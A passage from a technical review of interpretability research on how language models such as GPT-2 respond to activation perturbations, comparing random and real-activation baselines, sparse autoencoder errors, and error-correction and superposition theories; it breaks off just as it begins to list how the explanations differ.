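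Fernando and Guitchounts computed their very low numbers by passing each activation through a layer by itself, with no other tokens for attention to draw on, so their Jacobians aren't quite those of a model reading a text. They attribute the narrowing to training, because the effective number was about 326 in an untrained OLMo and 42 in the trained one. But it was about 4,006 for the untrained model's last layer alone, so multiplying many random layers together already causes a good deal of narrowing.

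The gains fall off gradually, with no clear cutoff between sensitive and insensitive directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last for each of four models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B), and fitted power laws to the largest 100 singular values. Under a power law, even directions with much smaller gains than the top ones still have some effect. These Jacobians describe the effect on the next token's position, whereas the plateau experiments measure the effect at the perturbed position itself. There, the residual stream also carries the perturbation forward directly.

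Some researchers average the Jacobians of many texts before computing the singular values. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) did this for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found that the singular values fall rapidly. They call the high-gain directions "live" and the others "quiet", and they warn that a quiet direction may still matter in some contexts. Ostrow and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution by constructing matrices with the same steeply falling singular values but different high-gain directions. The average of these matrices has equal gain in every direction. An averaged Jacobian can therefore misrepresent how concentrated the response is at any one base activation, which is what a perturbation experiment measures.

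### Are high-variance directions the sensitive ones?

According to the covariance formula, whether an isotropic baseline is fair depends on whether activations vary most along the directions with the highest gain. This can't be deduced mathematically, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions with the highest average gain can account for almost all of the activation variance or almost none of it.

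Most of the variance can lie in one direction. In the small model Pythia-160M, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single principal component holds 21 percent of the variance after layer 1 but about 93 percent after layers 3 to 5. In untrained copies of the model, a single component never holds more than about 5 percent. When one direction holds 93 percent of the variance, most covariance-matched mixtures point nearly along it or against it, so the formula gives little more than that direction's gain. A covariance-matched baseline can be almost as arbitrary as a single hand-picked direction.

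Variance is similarly concentrated in GPT-2. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that 2 of the model's 768 dimensions hold 90 percent of the variance after block 3. Salfati then added noise along each principal component in turn, with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the activation's norm, and measured the change in the log-probability of the next token. Averaged over tokens, the sensitivity was about the same for all 768 components.

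If that held exactly for the mean squared response, the covariance formula would give the same value for isotropic and covariance-matched directions. But Heimersheim and Mendel found that isotropic directions had much less effect on GPT-2 than covariance-matched ones. Their result may not conflict with Salfati's, since they used far larger perturbations at an earlier layer. Salfati's result is also compatible with a small sensitive subspace. If the subspace lies at an angle to all the principal components, each component contains an equal small share of it.

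For a more direct comparison, Ostrow and colleagues passed the top 50 principal components and 50 random directions through the Jacobians of their four models. The principal components produced surprisingly large responses. In Qwen3-14B, from the sixth direction on, these responses matched those to the directions the researchers had chosen for high average gain. In these models, a linear response alone should therefore give covariance-matched directions more effect than isotropic ones.

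Other evidence shows that removing low-variance directions can make a model's predictions much worse. Salfati kept only the high-variance part of GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Keeping 8 dimensions, which hold about 95 percent of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions, which hold 99.9 percent, still raised it to 145.

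Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, disturbed the low-variance part of activations without removing it. He separated each activation into the direction of the token the model was about to predict, two small subspaces in which activations vary most from prompt to prompt, and the remaining thousands of dimensions. At one early layer in each of ten models, he shuffled the coordinates of this remainder and flipped their signs at random, which preserves its length but randomizes its direction. On 84 varied prompts, only 6 percent of the continuations stayed the same, but most of the new ones were coherent. Guda classed 74 percent of all outputs as minor reframings and 15 percent as changes of mode or stance, and only 2.5 percent broke down.

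That doesn't make each low-variance direction especially sensitive, because the shuffle covers thousands of them at once. On another set of prompts, Guda found that halving the remainder, which keeps its direction, gave a KL divergence of 0.047, while shuffling it gave 2.85, about 60 times as much. Guda concludes that direction matters more than magnitude, but shuffling also moves the activation about 2.8 times as far as halving does. Since KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, the extra distance alone would give a factor of 8 at equal gain. Differences in gain and nonlinearity would account for the remaining factor of about 7.5.

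Guda also rotated activations within the subspaces at every step of text generation. The output changed after 1.2 tokens on average when he rotated the subspace with the highest variance, after 5.6 for the subspace with the next highest, and after 6.5 for a set of directions with still lower variance. Rotating a part of the activation moves it by an amount proportional to that part's length, so we can't tell from these results whether the output changed sooner because of higher gain or because of a larger push.

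*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found that learned steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, lay mostly outside the high-variance directions. Only 1 to 2 percent of their squared length was in the top tenth of principal components, compared with 10 percent for an isotropic direction. So there's no general rule that high variance means high sensitivity, or that it means low sensitivity. Researchers have to measure the gains at a particular layer to learn whether isotropic directions are a fair baseline there.

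### Where the linear account fails

In a linear model, the late-layer L2 distance is α‖Jv‖, which is a straight line through zero as a function of α. The direction v affects only the slope, and averaging over many directions gives another straight line through zero.

The L2 curves from GPT-2 begin as roughly straight lines, then rise steeply. A linear model can explain why the first stretch is steeper in some directions than in others, but it can't explain the later rise.

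Normalization by itself makes the response bend somewhat. On a straight line between two activations of norm 56 that are 40 units apart, the vector gets shorter toward the middle, so a step there turns it about 15 percent further than an equal step at either end. That might be enough to count as a first departure from a linear response, since Giglemiani and colleagues required only a 10 percent change in slope. But the bend is too gradual to explain a sharp step in the response.

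The remaining nonlinearity depends on which layers a perturbation passes through. Salfati used ordinary text to fit one linear map to what each block adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2, these maps explained about 95 percent of the variance in every block. In Mistral 7B, they explained 17 percent in the first block, rising to 93 percent in the last. Blocks that are nearly linear individually are less so in combination. When Salfati replaced five blocks in a row with linear maps, the fit fell from 94 to 60 percent, because each replacement changed the inputs to the next block.

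An L2 curve can stay low and then jump only if the Jacobian changes along the path, from a low gain near the base activation to a much higher one further out. Finlayson and colleagues' barriers between real activations are such high-gain stretches. A single fixed Jacobian can't produce this curve, no matter how uneven its gains are or which directions one chooses.

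## Does the difference survive a fairer random baseline?

In March and April 2024, a few months before Heimersheim and Mendel compared real and random targets, two other researchers compared SAEs with isotropic noise. Both found that SAE-related changes had a surprisingly large effect on a model's output. In September, Lee and Heimersheim re-examined these findings using a fairer kind of random direction. This removed most of the surprise, and they concluded that the comparison of real and random targets was also flawed.

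### SAEs against isotropic noise

Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on 2 million tokens. As a baseline, he moved each activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random change did. This worried users of SAEs, because training an SAE penalizes the size of its errors without measuring their effect on the model's predictions.

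Gurnee tested two simple explanations for the gap. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's norm hardly changed the predictions. The gap also remained when he changed only a single token, so errors building up across the text were not the cause. He suspected that the random baseline might be too weak, because a model may mostly ignore some dimensions of the residual stream, and part of the length of isotropic noise falls in those dimensions.

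In the linear model, KL divergence grows with the square of the gain for small changes, so a KL ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 requires only 1.5 to 2.1 times the gain of a typical isotropic direction. The contrastive directions that Shafran and Geva measured in larger models had about 1.9 times the capacity of isotropic ones. An SAE error could therefore produce a ratio in this range just by resembling other activation-derived directions.

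In a 2024 note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jack Lindsey tested individual SAE latents in a four-layer transformer. On texts where a latent was active, he either removed or doubled it and measured how much the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) rose. He tentatively concluded that SAE latents strongly affect the output, although he called isotropic noise a weak baseline for showing this.

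Removing a latent had a much larger effect than doubling it, and Giglemiani and colleagues add that dampening latents affected the output almost as much as removing them. The difference between removing and doubling is odd because both move the activation the same distance, in opposite directions. In a linear model, the late-layer state would move equally far either way. The loss is a less strict test, since it can rise for one step and fall for the opposite one.

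Normalization accounts for some of the asymmetry, because removing a component shortens the vector. Suppose the latent's contribution is at right angles to the rest of the activation and half as long. Removing it turns the vector by 27 degrees, and doubling it turns the vector by 18. But if the contribution is a fifth as long as the rest, the angles are 11.3 and 10.5 degrees, so normalization explains little of the asymmetry for an ordinary latent. Removing something the model is using seems to have a larger effect than adding more of it.

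### What a step toward another activation removes

Moving an activation toward a target also takes something away. A point on the straight line from the base activation x to a real activation r is

x + α(r − x) = (1 − α)x + αr

At α = 0.3, the mixture is 70 percent base activation and 30 percent target. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the model treats the mixture as a noisy base activation up to about this point, and as the target once the target's share reaches about 70 percent. They found that the KL divergence jumped only after more than 40 percent of the base activation had been replaced.

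We can work out how much of a difference direction goes into erasing the base. Suppose x and r both have norm N, and the cosine between them is c. The difference r − x then has length N√(2 − 2c), and its dot product with −x is N²(1 − c). Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine between the difference direction and the erasing direction −x:

√((1 − c)/2)

With c = 0.42, the average cosine that Giglemiani and colleagues measured between two real activations, the difference direction has a cosine of 0.54 with −x. An isotropic direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with −x, and is as likely to point the other way. Erasing the base activation accounts for 29 percent of the difference direction's squared length, compared with about 0.1 percent for an isotropic direction.

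The exact figure depends on where one measures from, which for the 0.42 is the SAE's decoder offset. Using the norm of 56 and the distance of 40 that the same team reports for layer 1, and assuming equal norms throughout, gives these alternatives:

| Activations measured from | Cosine between two real activations | Cosine of the difference with the erasing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.74 | 0.36 |
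| The SAE's decoder offset | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| The mean activation | 0 | 0.71 |

The last row holds for any model, because unrelated activations deviate from their mean in unrelated ways. It is arguably the most relevant row. The part that all activations share carries no information about the text, so to remove that information, a perturbation would have to erase the activation's deviation from the mean. Half of the squared length of a difference direction goes toward erasing this deviation.

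A mixture r₁ − r₂ has no such bias, because r₁ and r₂ resemble x equally on average and the subtraction cancels the resemblance. A particular mixture may still overlap heavily with x by chance after block 3 of GPT-2, where Salfati found that two dimensions contain most of the variance.

### Five directions at layer 6

Lee and Heimersheim compared five types of perturbation at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using the mean KL divergence at each perturbation length. One type used isotropic directions. The other four used either differences or mixtures of activations, and the activations were either real or covariance-matched.

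Difference directions changed the output more than mixtures did, for both real and covariance-matched activations. This is unsurprising at long lengths. Two real activations at this layer are 81.59 units apart on average, so a step of that length along a real difference typically replaces the whole activation with one from another text. The longest step in the experiment, 101 units, overshoots that second activation by about a quarter. A mixture of the same length adds to the base activation without removing it. Lee and Heimersheim also perturbed every token position at once, so a full-length step along a difference direction leaves almost nothing of the original text for later layers to use.

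The gap between differences and mixtures depends on the layer and the measure. In a longer forum post on the same experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) reports that the gap also appeared at layer 2 when he measured KL divergence, but was minimal for layer 2 when he measured the L2 distance at layer 11.

Covariance-matched mixtures had a much larger effect than isotropic directions, which agrees with Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier result for difference directions. Neither kind of direction systematically erases the base activation, so erasure does not explain why isotropic noise has a weak effect.

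Real and covariance-matched mixtures had nearly the same effect, though the effect of real mixtures was slightly larger. Lee's forum post shows the same small difference at every layer when the perturbations are the same length as the SAE's errors. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison of directions at layer 6 on 15 million tokens instead of 2 million and got the same result.

A linear model predicts the near-tie, because the two kinds of mixture have the same covariance. But the lengths in this experiment go well beyond the range where a linear model should hold. If real activations had a finer structure that gave the directions between them an especially large effect, that structure could easily have changed the average at these lengths. It may still affect the shape of individual curves, which the mean can hide.

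### SAE errors and features against the new baseline

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. SAE reconstructions again changed the output far more than isotropic noise of the same length. Mixtures of that length came much closer to the effect of the SAE reconstructions, and at layer 6, SAEs with different levels of sparsity had nearly the same KL divergence as covariance-matched mixtures. At other layers of GPT-2, the SAE error was sometimes more damaging than the mixture and sometimes less. Lee could not say whether the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves caused the variation.

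*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) says this follow-up work showed that Gurnee's effect disappears with the better baseline. This summary is about right for layer 6 but overstates the result for the model as a whole.

Their own experiments help explain why isotropic noise was such a poor match for SAE errors. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear map from the original activation to the error vector explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The SAEs consistently missed certain subspaces of the activations, so their errors pointed in directions that real activations use.

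This means that an SAE error also erases part of the base activation. If the SAE acts roughly like a projection and leaves a tenth of the activation's variance unexplained, replacing the activation with its reconstruction moves it in a direction whose cosine with the erasing direction is about 0.32. In practice, SAE errors will usually involve the original activation, although Lee and Heimersheim defend mixtures as a fair baseline because the errors do not necessarily do so. A baseline that erased as much as the SAE does would probably raise the KL divergence further, so correcting for this should make SAE errors look even less abnormal.

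Engels and colleagues also split each error into the part they could predict linearly and the remainder. They argue that the predictable part contains more features the SAE has not yet learned, partly because new SAEs trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable latents. Both parts raised the loss in proportion to their size, but we would expect the predictable part to raise it more for its size if feature directions were much more potent than others. This is only modest evidence against feature directions being special, because the evidence about what each part contains is indirect.

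The new baseline also weakens the case that SAE latents have unusually large effects. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive on the text. All of these directions had more effect than isotropic noise, as in Lindsey's experiment, but whether they had more effect than a covariance-matched mixture depended on the SAE. Directions from sparser SAEs, which use fewer latents per activation, had larger effects. Lee notes that these directions may just be closer to the top principal components, in which case their larger effects would be little evidence about features.

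End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the language model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim compared three SAEs that use around 30 latents per activation: an ordinary one, an end-to-end one, and an end-to-end one that also has to preserve later layers' activations. The plain end-to-end SAE had the weakest directions, though one might expect its training to give its latents the largest effect on those predictions. Its reconstruction errors had little effect until they extended them to about 50 units, where the KL divergence rose sharply.

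Their explanation is that end-to-end directions are more isotropic. The SAE can keep its predictions accurate by putting its errors into parts of the space that the model hardly responds to, so low KL divergence during training doesn't guarantee directions with a strong effect on the model. The result also illustrates how much a direction's effect depends on whether it lies where real activations vary, even before considering whether it represents a feature.

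### Does erasure explain the gap between real and random targets?

In his September 2024 note on the July report, Heimersheim wrote, "I'm less confident into the sensitive directions results in this post." In their paper, he and Lee describe the original finding as "likely influenced by the negative activation component".

Lee and Heimersheim's reasoning relies on the mixtures. Real differences had beaten covariance-matched differences, and they did so again at layer 6. When Lee and Heimersheim removed −x from both, the gap nearly closed, so −x seemed to be responsible for it.

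The directions toward real activations and toward covariance-matched random targets both contain −x, where x is the base activation. Because the targets share a mean and covariance, steps toward them erase x equally on average. This erasure makes difference directions stronger than mixtures or isotropic noise, but it can't make real targets stronger than covariance-matched ones unless it interacts with something else that distinguishes the two kinds of target.

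The replacement may matter more once the base activation x has faded. Near x, the model may treat anything added as noise. Once half of x is gone, 50 percent of a real activation could be enough to determine the output, while 50 percent of a random one might not be. A mixture experiment would not show this difference, because x never fades systematically in it.

The destination could also matter. A line toward a real activation ends at a point that the model handles normally and that may have its own plateau, whereas adding r₁ − r₂ to x doesn't lead to any particular activation. If so, mixtures would remove both the unwanted erasure and the effect that the original experiment measured.

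A less interesting explanation for the small gap, which Lee mentions as a possibility, is that real mixtures contain negative features. In a real difference, subtracting x reduces features that are present. In a real mixture, subtracting r₂ mostly gives absent features negative values, which the model may not use. If half of a mixture's squared length comes from these unused values, its useful length is only about 71 percent of its nominal length. A real mixture would then be a poor stand-in for a feature direction, and a near-tie with a random mixture would be weak evidence against features.

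A direction from the mean activation to a real activation would help separate these possibilities, because it adds a real activation's features without subtracting the features of the base activation or of another text. It could be compared with a direction from the mean to a covariance-matched activation. Lee and Heimersheim did not include it among the five directions they tested.

Results from the early layers also cast doubt on erasure as the explanation. The original comparisons used layer 1, where Giglemiani and colleagues measured a gap of about 22 percent in late-layer L2 distance. At layer 2, using a similar measure, Lee found hardly any difference between difference directions and mixtures. If the erasing component adds so little to the response at that depth, it is unlikely to be the main reason why perturbations toward real targets took effect sooner.

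### Does rotation remove the erasing component?

In the July report, perturbations toward real activations also took effect sooner than random ones when the perturbation was spherical, which removes the same amount of x regardless of the target. Rotating x toward r − x is the same as rotating it toward r, because the rotation depends only on the part of a direction perpendicular to x.

This makes rotation fairer for comparing difference directions with other kinds, but some erasure remains. Turning x toward any other activation also turns it toward the mean that all activations share, and so away from what is distinctive about x. Suppose the mean is at right angles to the deviations from it. Then, with the layer 1 norm of 56 and distance of 40, the part of the step at right angles to x has a cosine of 0.56 with the direction that erases x's deviation, compared with 0.71 for the straight step.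 An isotropic direction still has a cosine near zero after its component along x is removed.

This remaining erasure is again equal on average for real and covariance-matched targets. The spherical results from July 2024 therefore support a real difference between the two kinds of target in GPT-2. They don't show that directions built from real activations are potent in general, because the results with mixtures are evidence against that. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later used both safeguards in their strictest control, which combined rotation with averaged real mixtures.

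### Larger gradients along real differences

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), from a separate group, reports a result that seems to contradict the near-tie between mixtures. The group computed the gradient of GPT-2's loss at real activations, which gives the slope of the loss for a very small step in any direction. From layer 3 onward, the average absolute slope was significantly larger along differences between real activations than along either isotropic or covariance-adjusted random directions.

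They write these differences as xᵢ − xⱼ for arbitrary activations. The differences are therefore real mixtures with no systematic −x, so erasure can't explain the result. Lee and Heimersheim found the near-tie at the input to layer 6, which is also within the range of layers where Olmo and colleagues found a gap.

The two studies use different measures, but they are closely related for small steps. If a model's probabilities match how often each token comes next, the average squared slope of the loss along a direction equals Var_P(δ) for a step of length one, which also determines the KL divergence for small changes. A direction with a steeper loss should therefore also produce more KL divergence at first.

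The covariance formula implies that real and covariance-matched mixtures have the same average squared slope before rescaling. A gap like the one Olmo and colleagues found must therefore come from how they built or averaged the directions.

The paper's covariance-adjusted directions are the most likely source. The paper refers to Lee and Heimersheim for them, but its own description is unclear about whether each one is a difference between two random activations or a single random activation. A single random activation includes the mean, which would make up about 74 percent of its squared length with the layer 1 figures. If the loss hardly changes along the mean, the slope along such a direction would be only about half as steep as along a mixture, and the slope along real differences would be steeper for a reason unrelated to features.

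Scaling could also produce a gap. Suppose a few tokens have enormous activations along one or two dimensions and account for most of the variance. A typical real mixture would contain none of these tokens, but nearly every covariance-matched mixture would have a large component along those dimensions. Once scaled to length one, the random mixture would have only small components along the other dimensions. GPT-2's variance is very concentrated after block 3, which is about where the gap begins. But if this explains the gap, the same imbalance should have appeared in Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures at layer 6, unless the two groups sampled tokens differently.

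So the gradient result is weak evidence that real directions are special, though it is compatible with the slight advantage Lee found for real mixtures. It is also of limited use for explaining plateaus. Olmo and colleagues point out that if a model is robust to small noise, the gradient at an activation may not predict how the model responds to larger perturbations. In their tests on isotropic noise, gradients predicted the change in loss best for small perturbations and in later layers. The original experiments made large perturbations at layer 1, before the layers where the gradients show a consistent gap. Real targets still took effect sooner there.

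## Could models be correcting small errors?

GPT-2's response curves stay low and then jump, which no fixed Jacobian can produce. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for such curves because of a theory about superposition. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, every active feature leaks a little onto the others. A model that computes with these features through many layers may have to keep removing this leakage. Whatever removes it would also remove an experimenter's small perturbation.

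### Why leakage builds up

When a later layer reads a feature, by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, it also picks up a contribution from every other active feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, calls these contributions cross-talk and gives a lower limit on the overlaps that cause them. For n directions in d dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least

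(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, the lower limit on the typical cosine between features is 0.035. Random directions have a typical cosine of 0.036, so a model can't make the average overlap much smaller, although it can limit the larger overlaps to features that rarely occur together.

The leaks also add up. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) notes that when k features of strength 1 are active in d dimensions, the total leakage onto another feature is about √(k/d). With 20 active features and 768 dimensions, that is 0.16, so an absent feature typically reads as 0.16 or −0.16 instead of zero.

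This does little harm if the model only reads its features once, at the end. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a network computes with them. They treat each feature as 0 or 1, with only a few 1s at a time, and require a single layer to compute the logical AND of every pair. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million outputs, too many for each to have its own neuron.

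In their solution, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. The average of the neurons whose subsets contain both features A and B indicates whether both are present. Other active features sometimes make these neurons fire too, but this is rare when few features are active, so the average is approximately correct. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains all the pairwise ANDs in readable form. Training might therefore find something similar without having to build it from scratch.

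In a stack of such layers, small errors in one layer's outputs become errors in the next layer's inputs and can grow exponentially with depth. An error of 0.01 that triples at every layer exceeds 1 after five layers, and by then the readout is useless. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, say that accumulating errors confined an earlier version of the AND construction to one layer, and they offer one without this limit. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a forum post about packing many small networks into one, corrects a previous post whose construction turned out to produce errors that grow very large over several layers.

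### How a layer could remove it

A linear layer can't remove the leakage. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes this limit as an error floor. When features far outnumber the d dimensions, a linear readout can't get its errors much below 1/√d. A threshold avoids this floor because the leakage only has to stay below the level at which the network would treat it as a real feature.

Hänni and colleagues build an error-correction layer on this principle. They assign each feature a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, where s is the greatest number of features active at once, and give it a random sign at each one. The layer reads every feature from the incoming activation and adds its value, with the right sign, to each neuron in its set. Each neuron then holds a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1, plus a sum of small errors from leakage, which largely cancel because their signs are random.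 A staircase function built from ReLUs rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number, as long as the error is less than 1/3, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.

The rounding introduces its own errors when three or more active features share a neuron, because the staircase stops at 2. Such collisions are rare if features are sparse. Hänni and colleagues place a correction layer after every layer of ANDs, so half of the network's layers only correct errors. The resulting network can run very deep circuits with more features than dimensions.

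No threshold can undo every kind of interference. The survey gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, the readouts for the other two are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero, which recovers the right answer exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were active. So the theory needs sparse features both to keep the leakage small and to avoid collisions like this one.

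It also relies on features being either on or off, since rounding requires gaps between the permitted values. The degree of politeness in a text, for example, has no such gaps. The proofs use plain stacks of ReLU layers without attention, and the results hold for very large networks. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge all this and add that their whole way of looking at computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

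GPT-2 small may not be large enough for the simplest version of error correction. With 20 active features, a cut-off at 1/3 on each readout would let leakage through on nearly 400 of 10,000 features. Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a single layer of thresholds needs to get every pairwise AND right. For 768 dimensions and 10,000 features, their formulas allow only about 5 to 12 active features, though the formulas are accurate only for much larger systems. The SAE that Giglemiani and colleagues used has about 21 active features at layer 1. Heimersheim guesses that the difference between two activations contains a couple of hundred features, which implies about 100 in each. A trained model needs only a few of the 50 million pairs, which is easier than what the proofs require, but by these estimates GPT-2 small would still have little spare capacity.

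We also don't know whether training leads to this solution. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on the pairwise AND task. The network learned to spread each computation over as many neurons as possible, which also reduces error, instead of using the sparse arrangement of Hänni and colleagues. But it had only one layer of ANDs, so errors could not build up.

### A prediction about directions

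Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni first described the theory in a forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, and later expanded part of it into the paper with Chan. In a comment on Gurnee's post, one of the three also applied the theory to his finding that SAE errors change GPT-2's output more than random noise does.

The comment describes a threshold below which later layers treat a readout as zero. Hänni and colleagues write this as a noise filter:

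NF(r) = r if |r| > ε, and 0 otherwise

A small random vector is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so it changes each readout only slightly, and the filter removes those changes. A vector of the same length along a feature direction changes one readout by its full length, which is too much for the filter to remove. The commenter predicted that the KL divergence, measured over a small sphere around an activation, would spike in the feature directions. On this view, Gurnee's result was mildly good news for SAEs, since the damage would come from their errors lying along real features.

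The commenter, who had thought about this for less than ten minutes, noted that the argument is weaker if an SAE gets the directions wrong as well as the strengths, which real SAEs probably do. A reply raised the variation in Gurnee's data as another problem. If the theory were right, SAE errors should nearly always do more damage than random vectors of the same length, but many did about as much as an average random vector, while others did far more.

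Heimersheim and Mendel used the same idea to explain why GPT-2 responded sooner to perturbations toward real activations. They suggested that these directions concentrate the change on fewer features, so it reaches the threshold earlier.

### How far is it to the threshold?

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose 10,000 features point in random directions in a 768-dimensional space, and a readout has to change by 1 before later layers respond. A step along a pure feature direction must then have a length of 1 to get a response.

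The projection of a random unit vector onto any one feature is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√768, or 0.036. The largest of 10,000 such projections is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.14, and later layers will respond to that one first. A random perturbation therefore needs a length of about 7 to push its first readout over the threshold.

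A direction made of k features in equal parts has a projection of 1/√k on each. If we ignore the leakage among features for now, the lengths are:

| Direction | Largest projection on a feature | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 1 |
| Equal blend of 10 features | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Equal blend of 50 features | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| Equal blend of 200 features | 0.07 | 14 |
| Isotropic random | 0.14 | 7 |

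A blend of about 50 or more features has no advantage over a random direction, and Heimersheim and Mendel expected a difference between real activations to contain a couple of hundred. So the threshold argument is a good explanation of why a pure feature direction should have a strong effect, but in this simple form it doesn't explain their result, which was about differences between real activations.

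Leakage makes the argument slightly stronger. A blend of 200 features also leaks onto all the features, including its own members, with the same standard deviation of 0.036 as a random vector. The member that receives the most leakage has its own 0.07 plus about 0.10 from leakage, for a total of 0.17. The blend then needs a length of about 6, compared with 7 for a random direction.

Unequal weights could matter much more. In an average activation at layer 1, the strongest SAE latent makes up 49 percent of the total. If the strongest latents of two such activations have a cosine of 0.42 (the value Giglemiani and colleagues measured between activations), and the other latents share the rest equally, the difference between the two activations has a projection of about 0.5 on each of the strongest latents. A perturbation along this difference would cross the threshold at a length of about 2,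 regardless of the number of weak latents.

The threshold theory may predict too large an effect. It predicts that a real difference needs less than a third of the length of a random direction, whereas the gap between real and covariance-matched targets was about 22 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a covariance-matched direction is not isotropic. If strong, common features account for much of the variance, a covariance-matched direction will also have large projections on them. The theory would then agree with the finding that isotropic directions are much weaker than covariance-matched ones, but it would need a fuller account of real activations to explain why real and covariance-matched targets still differ.

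The estimate also changes if later layers combine many readouts. Suppose a neuron reads 50 of the 200 features in the blend, all with matching signs. The blend's projection on that neuron's input direction is √(50/200), or 0.5, even though its projection on each feature is only 0.07. A random direction's projection on the neuron's input direction is typically no larger than its projection on a single feature. Real activations might well have this property, since features of the same text occur together. But then the neuron's input direction acts like a feature itself, and the original count of about 200 features was too high.

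A late-layer distance of 20 or a KL divergence of 0.5 may also require many readouts to change. At a length of 14, where the equal blend brings its own 200 features to the threshold, a random direction has pushed about 500 of the 10,000 readouts past it in either direction. The number of readouts that cross therefore gives the blend little advantage. For the blend to have a clear advantage, it would have to matter which readouts cross, for example because features that belong together drive later computation and a random assortment does not.

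Heimersheim found another reason for caution when he fed random directions into an SAE. Each activated between 10 and 20,000 latents, most often around 30, so by this measure many random directions look as concentrated as real ones. He was unsure whether the SAE's encoder was the right tool for this.

### Does any of this need superposition?

Chan, a co-author of the theory, thought the GPT-2 results hardly tested it. In his comment on the July 2024 report, he argued that two ordinary assumptions are enough to explain them. One is that the model behaves correctly on normal text, which accounts for the plateaus. The other is that it stores information along particular directions and reads it from them. A push along one of these directions has a large effect, but most random directions are nearly at right angles to them, so a random push usually has little. He regarded the experiments mainly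 as a check that the methods worked.

The threshold calculation supports him. If the model had no superposition, with just 768 features at exact right angles, the largest projection of a random unit vector would drop from 0.14 to about 0.11, because there would be fewer features for it to align with by chance. A pure feature direction would then have almost a ninefold advantage over a random one, compared with sevenfold with superposition. A large gap between feature directions and random directions is therefore no evidence of superposition, which if anything makes the gap smaller.

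Heimersheim conceded this in his reply. He had taken superposition for granted and was interested in the error correction. But he did not accept correct behaviour as an explanation of the plateaus, because it leaves open how the model manages to be insensitive. He went through the possibilities:

- The probabilities might shift without changing the top answer. He didn't think the KL divergence would then look as it did.
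- The final conversion into probabilities might hide the change. His test on the last layer spoke against this.
- Later layers might shrink the perturbation when the activation is a normal one. The late-layer L2 curves pointed to this, and it would need some mechanism, such as ReLUs with thresholds to pass.

He concluded that some kind of error correction was still necessary, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires.

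Both seem right, but about different results. Chan's second assumption explains why directions differ in strength, but not why a curve stays low and then jumps. His first assumption does imply a flat region, but it only describes what a well-trained model must do. A network with 768 separate features and a threshold on each would be consistent with both views, and it would have no superposition.

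### Basins and curved surfaces

Some explanations don't involve feature directions. A model might learn to be robust, so that each real activation is surrounded by a broad region, or basin, where later layers produce nearly the same result. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list this as an alternative to their own account and note that a model could have such basins whether or not it corrects errors feature by feature.

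The best evidence for basins comes from Finlayson and colleagues, who found the barriers between pairs of real activations. They think that the layers passively funnel activations toward regions that lead to coherent text. To test this, they measured how much a block of layers lengthens or shortens an activation. Real activations grow moderately, while covariance-matched activations grow less and shrink at many layers. At the layers where the two differ most clearly, the real activation grows more than the covariance-matched one in 96.5 to 99.7 percent of pairs, depending on the model.

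When Finlayson and colleagues put synthetic activations into Llama and followed them through further layers, the growth gradually became normal. They take this as a sign that the model moves synthetic activations into more natural regions.

This drift is weaker than error correction in the sense of Hänni and colleagues. Every layer adds its own output to the residual stream, so a random vector could start to grow normally because ordinary content has diluted it. Even if the model does move the vector to a natural region, error correction requires that region to be the right one. For example, a layer that rounds 0.2 back to 0 removes the noise and restores the original value. A random vector has no original value to restore, so its drift can't show whether a slightly perturbed real activation returns to where it started.

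A related idea is that real activations lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. If a perturbation moves an activation off this surface, later layers might push it back toward the surface. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that this would also produce plateaus, without requiring feature directions that stay the same across the space. A random perturbation points almost entirely off the surface, so the model would remove most of it. The directions that matter would run along the surface, and because the surface is curved, they would change from one activation to the next.

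The explanations lead to different expectations:

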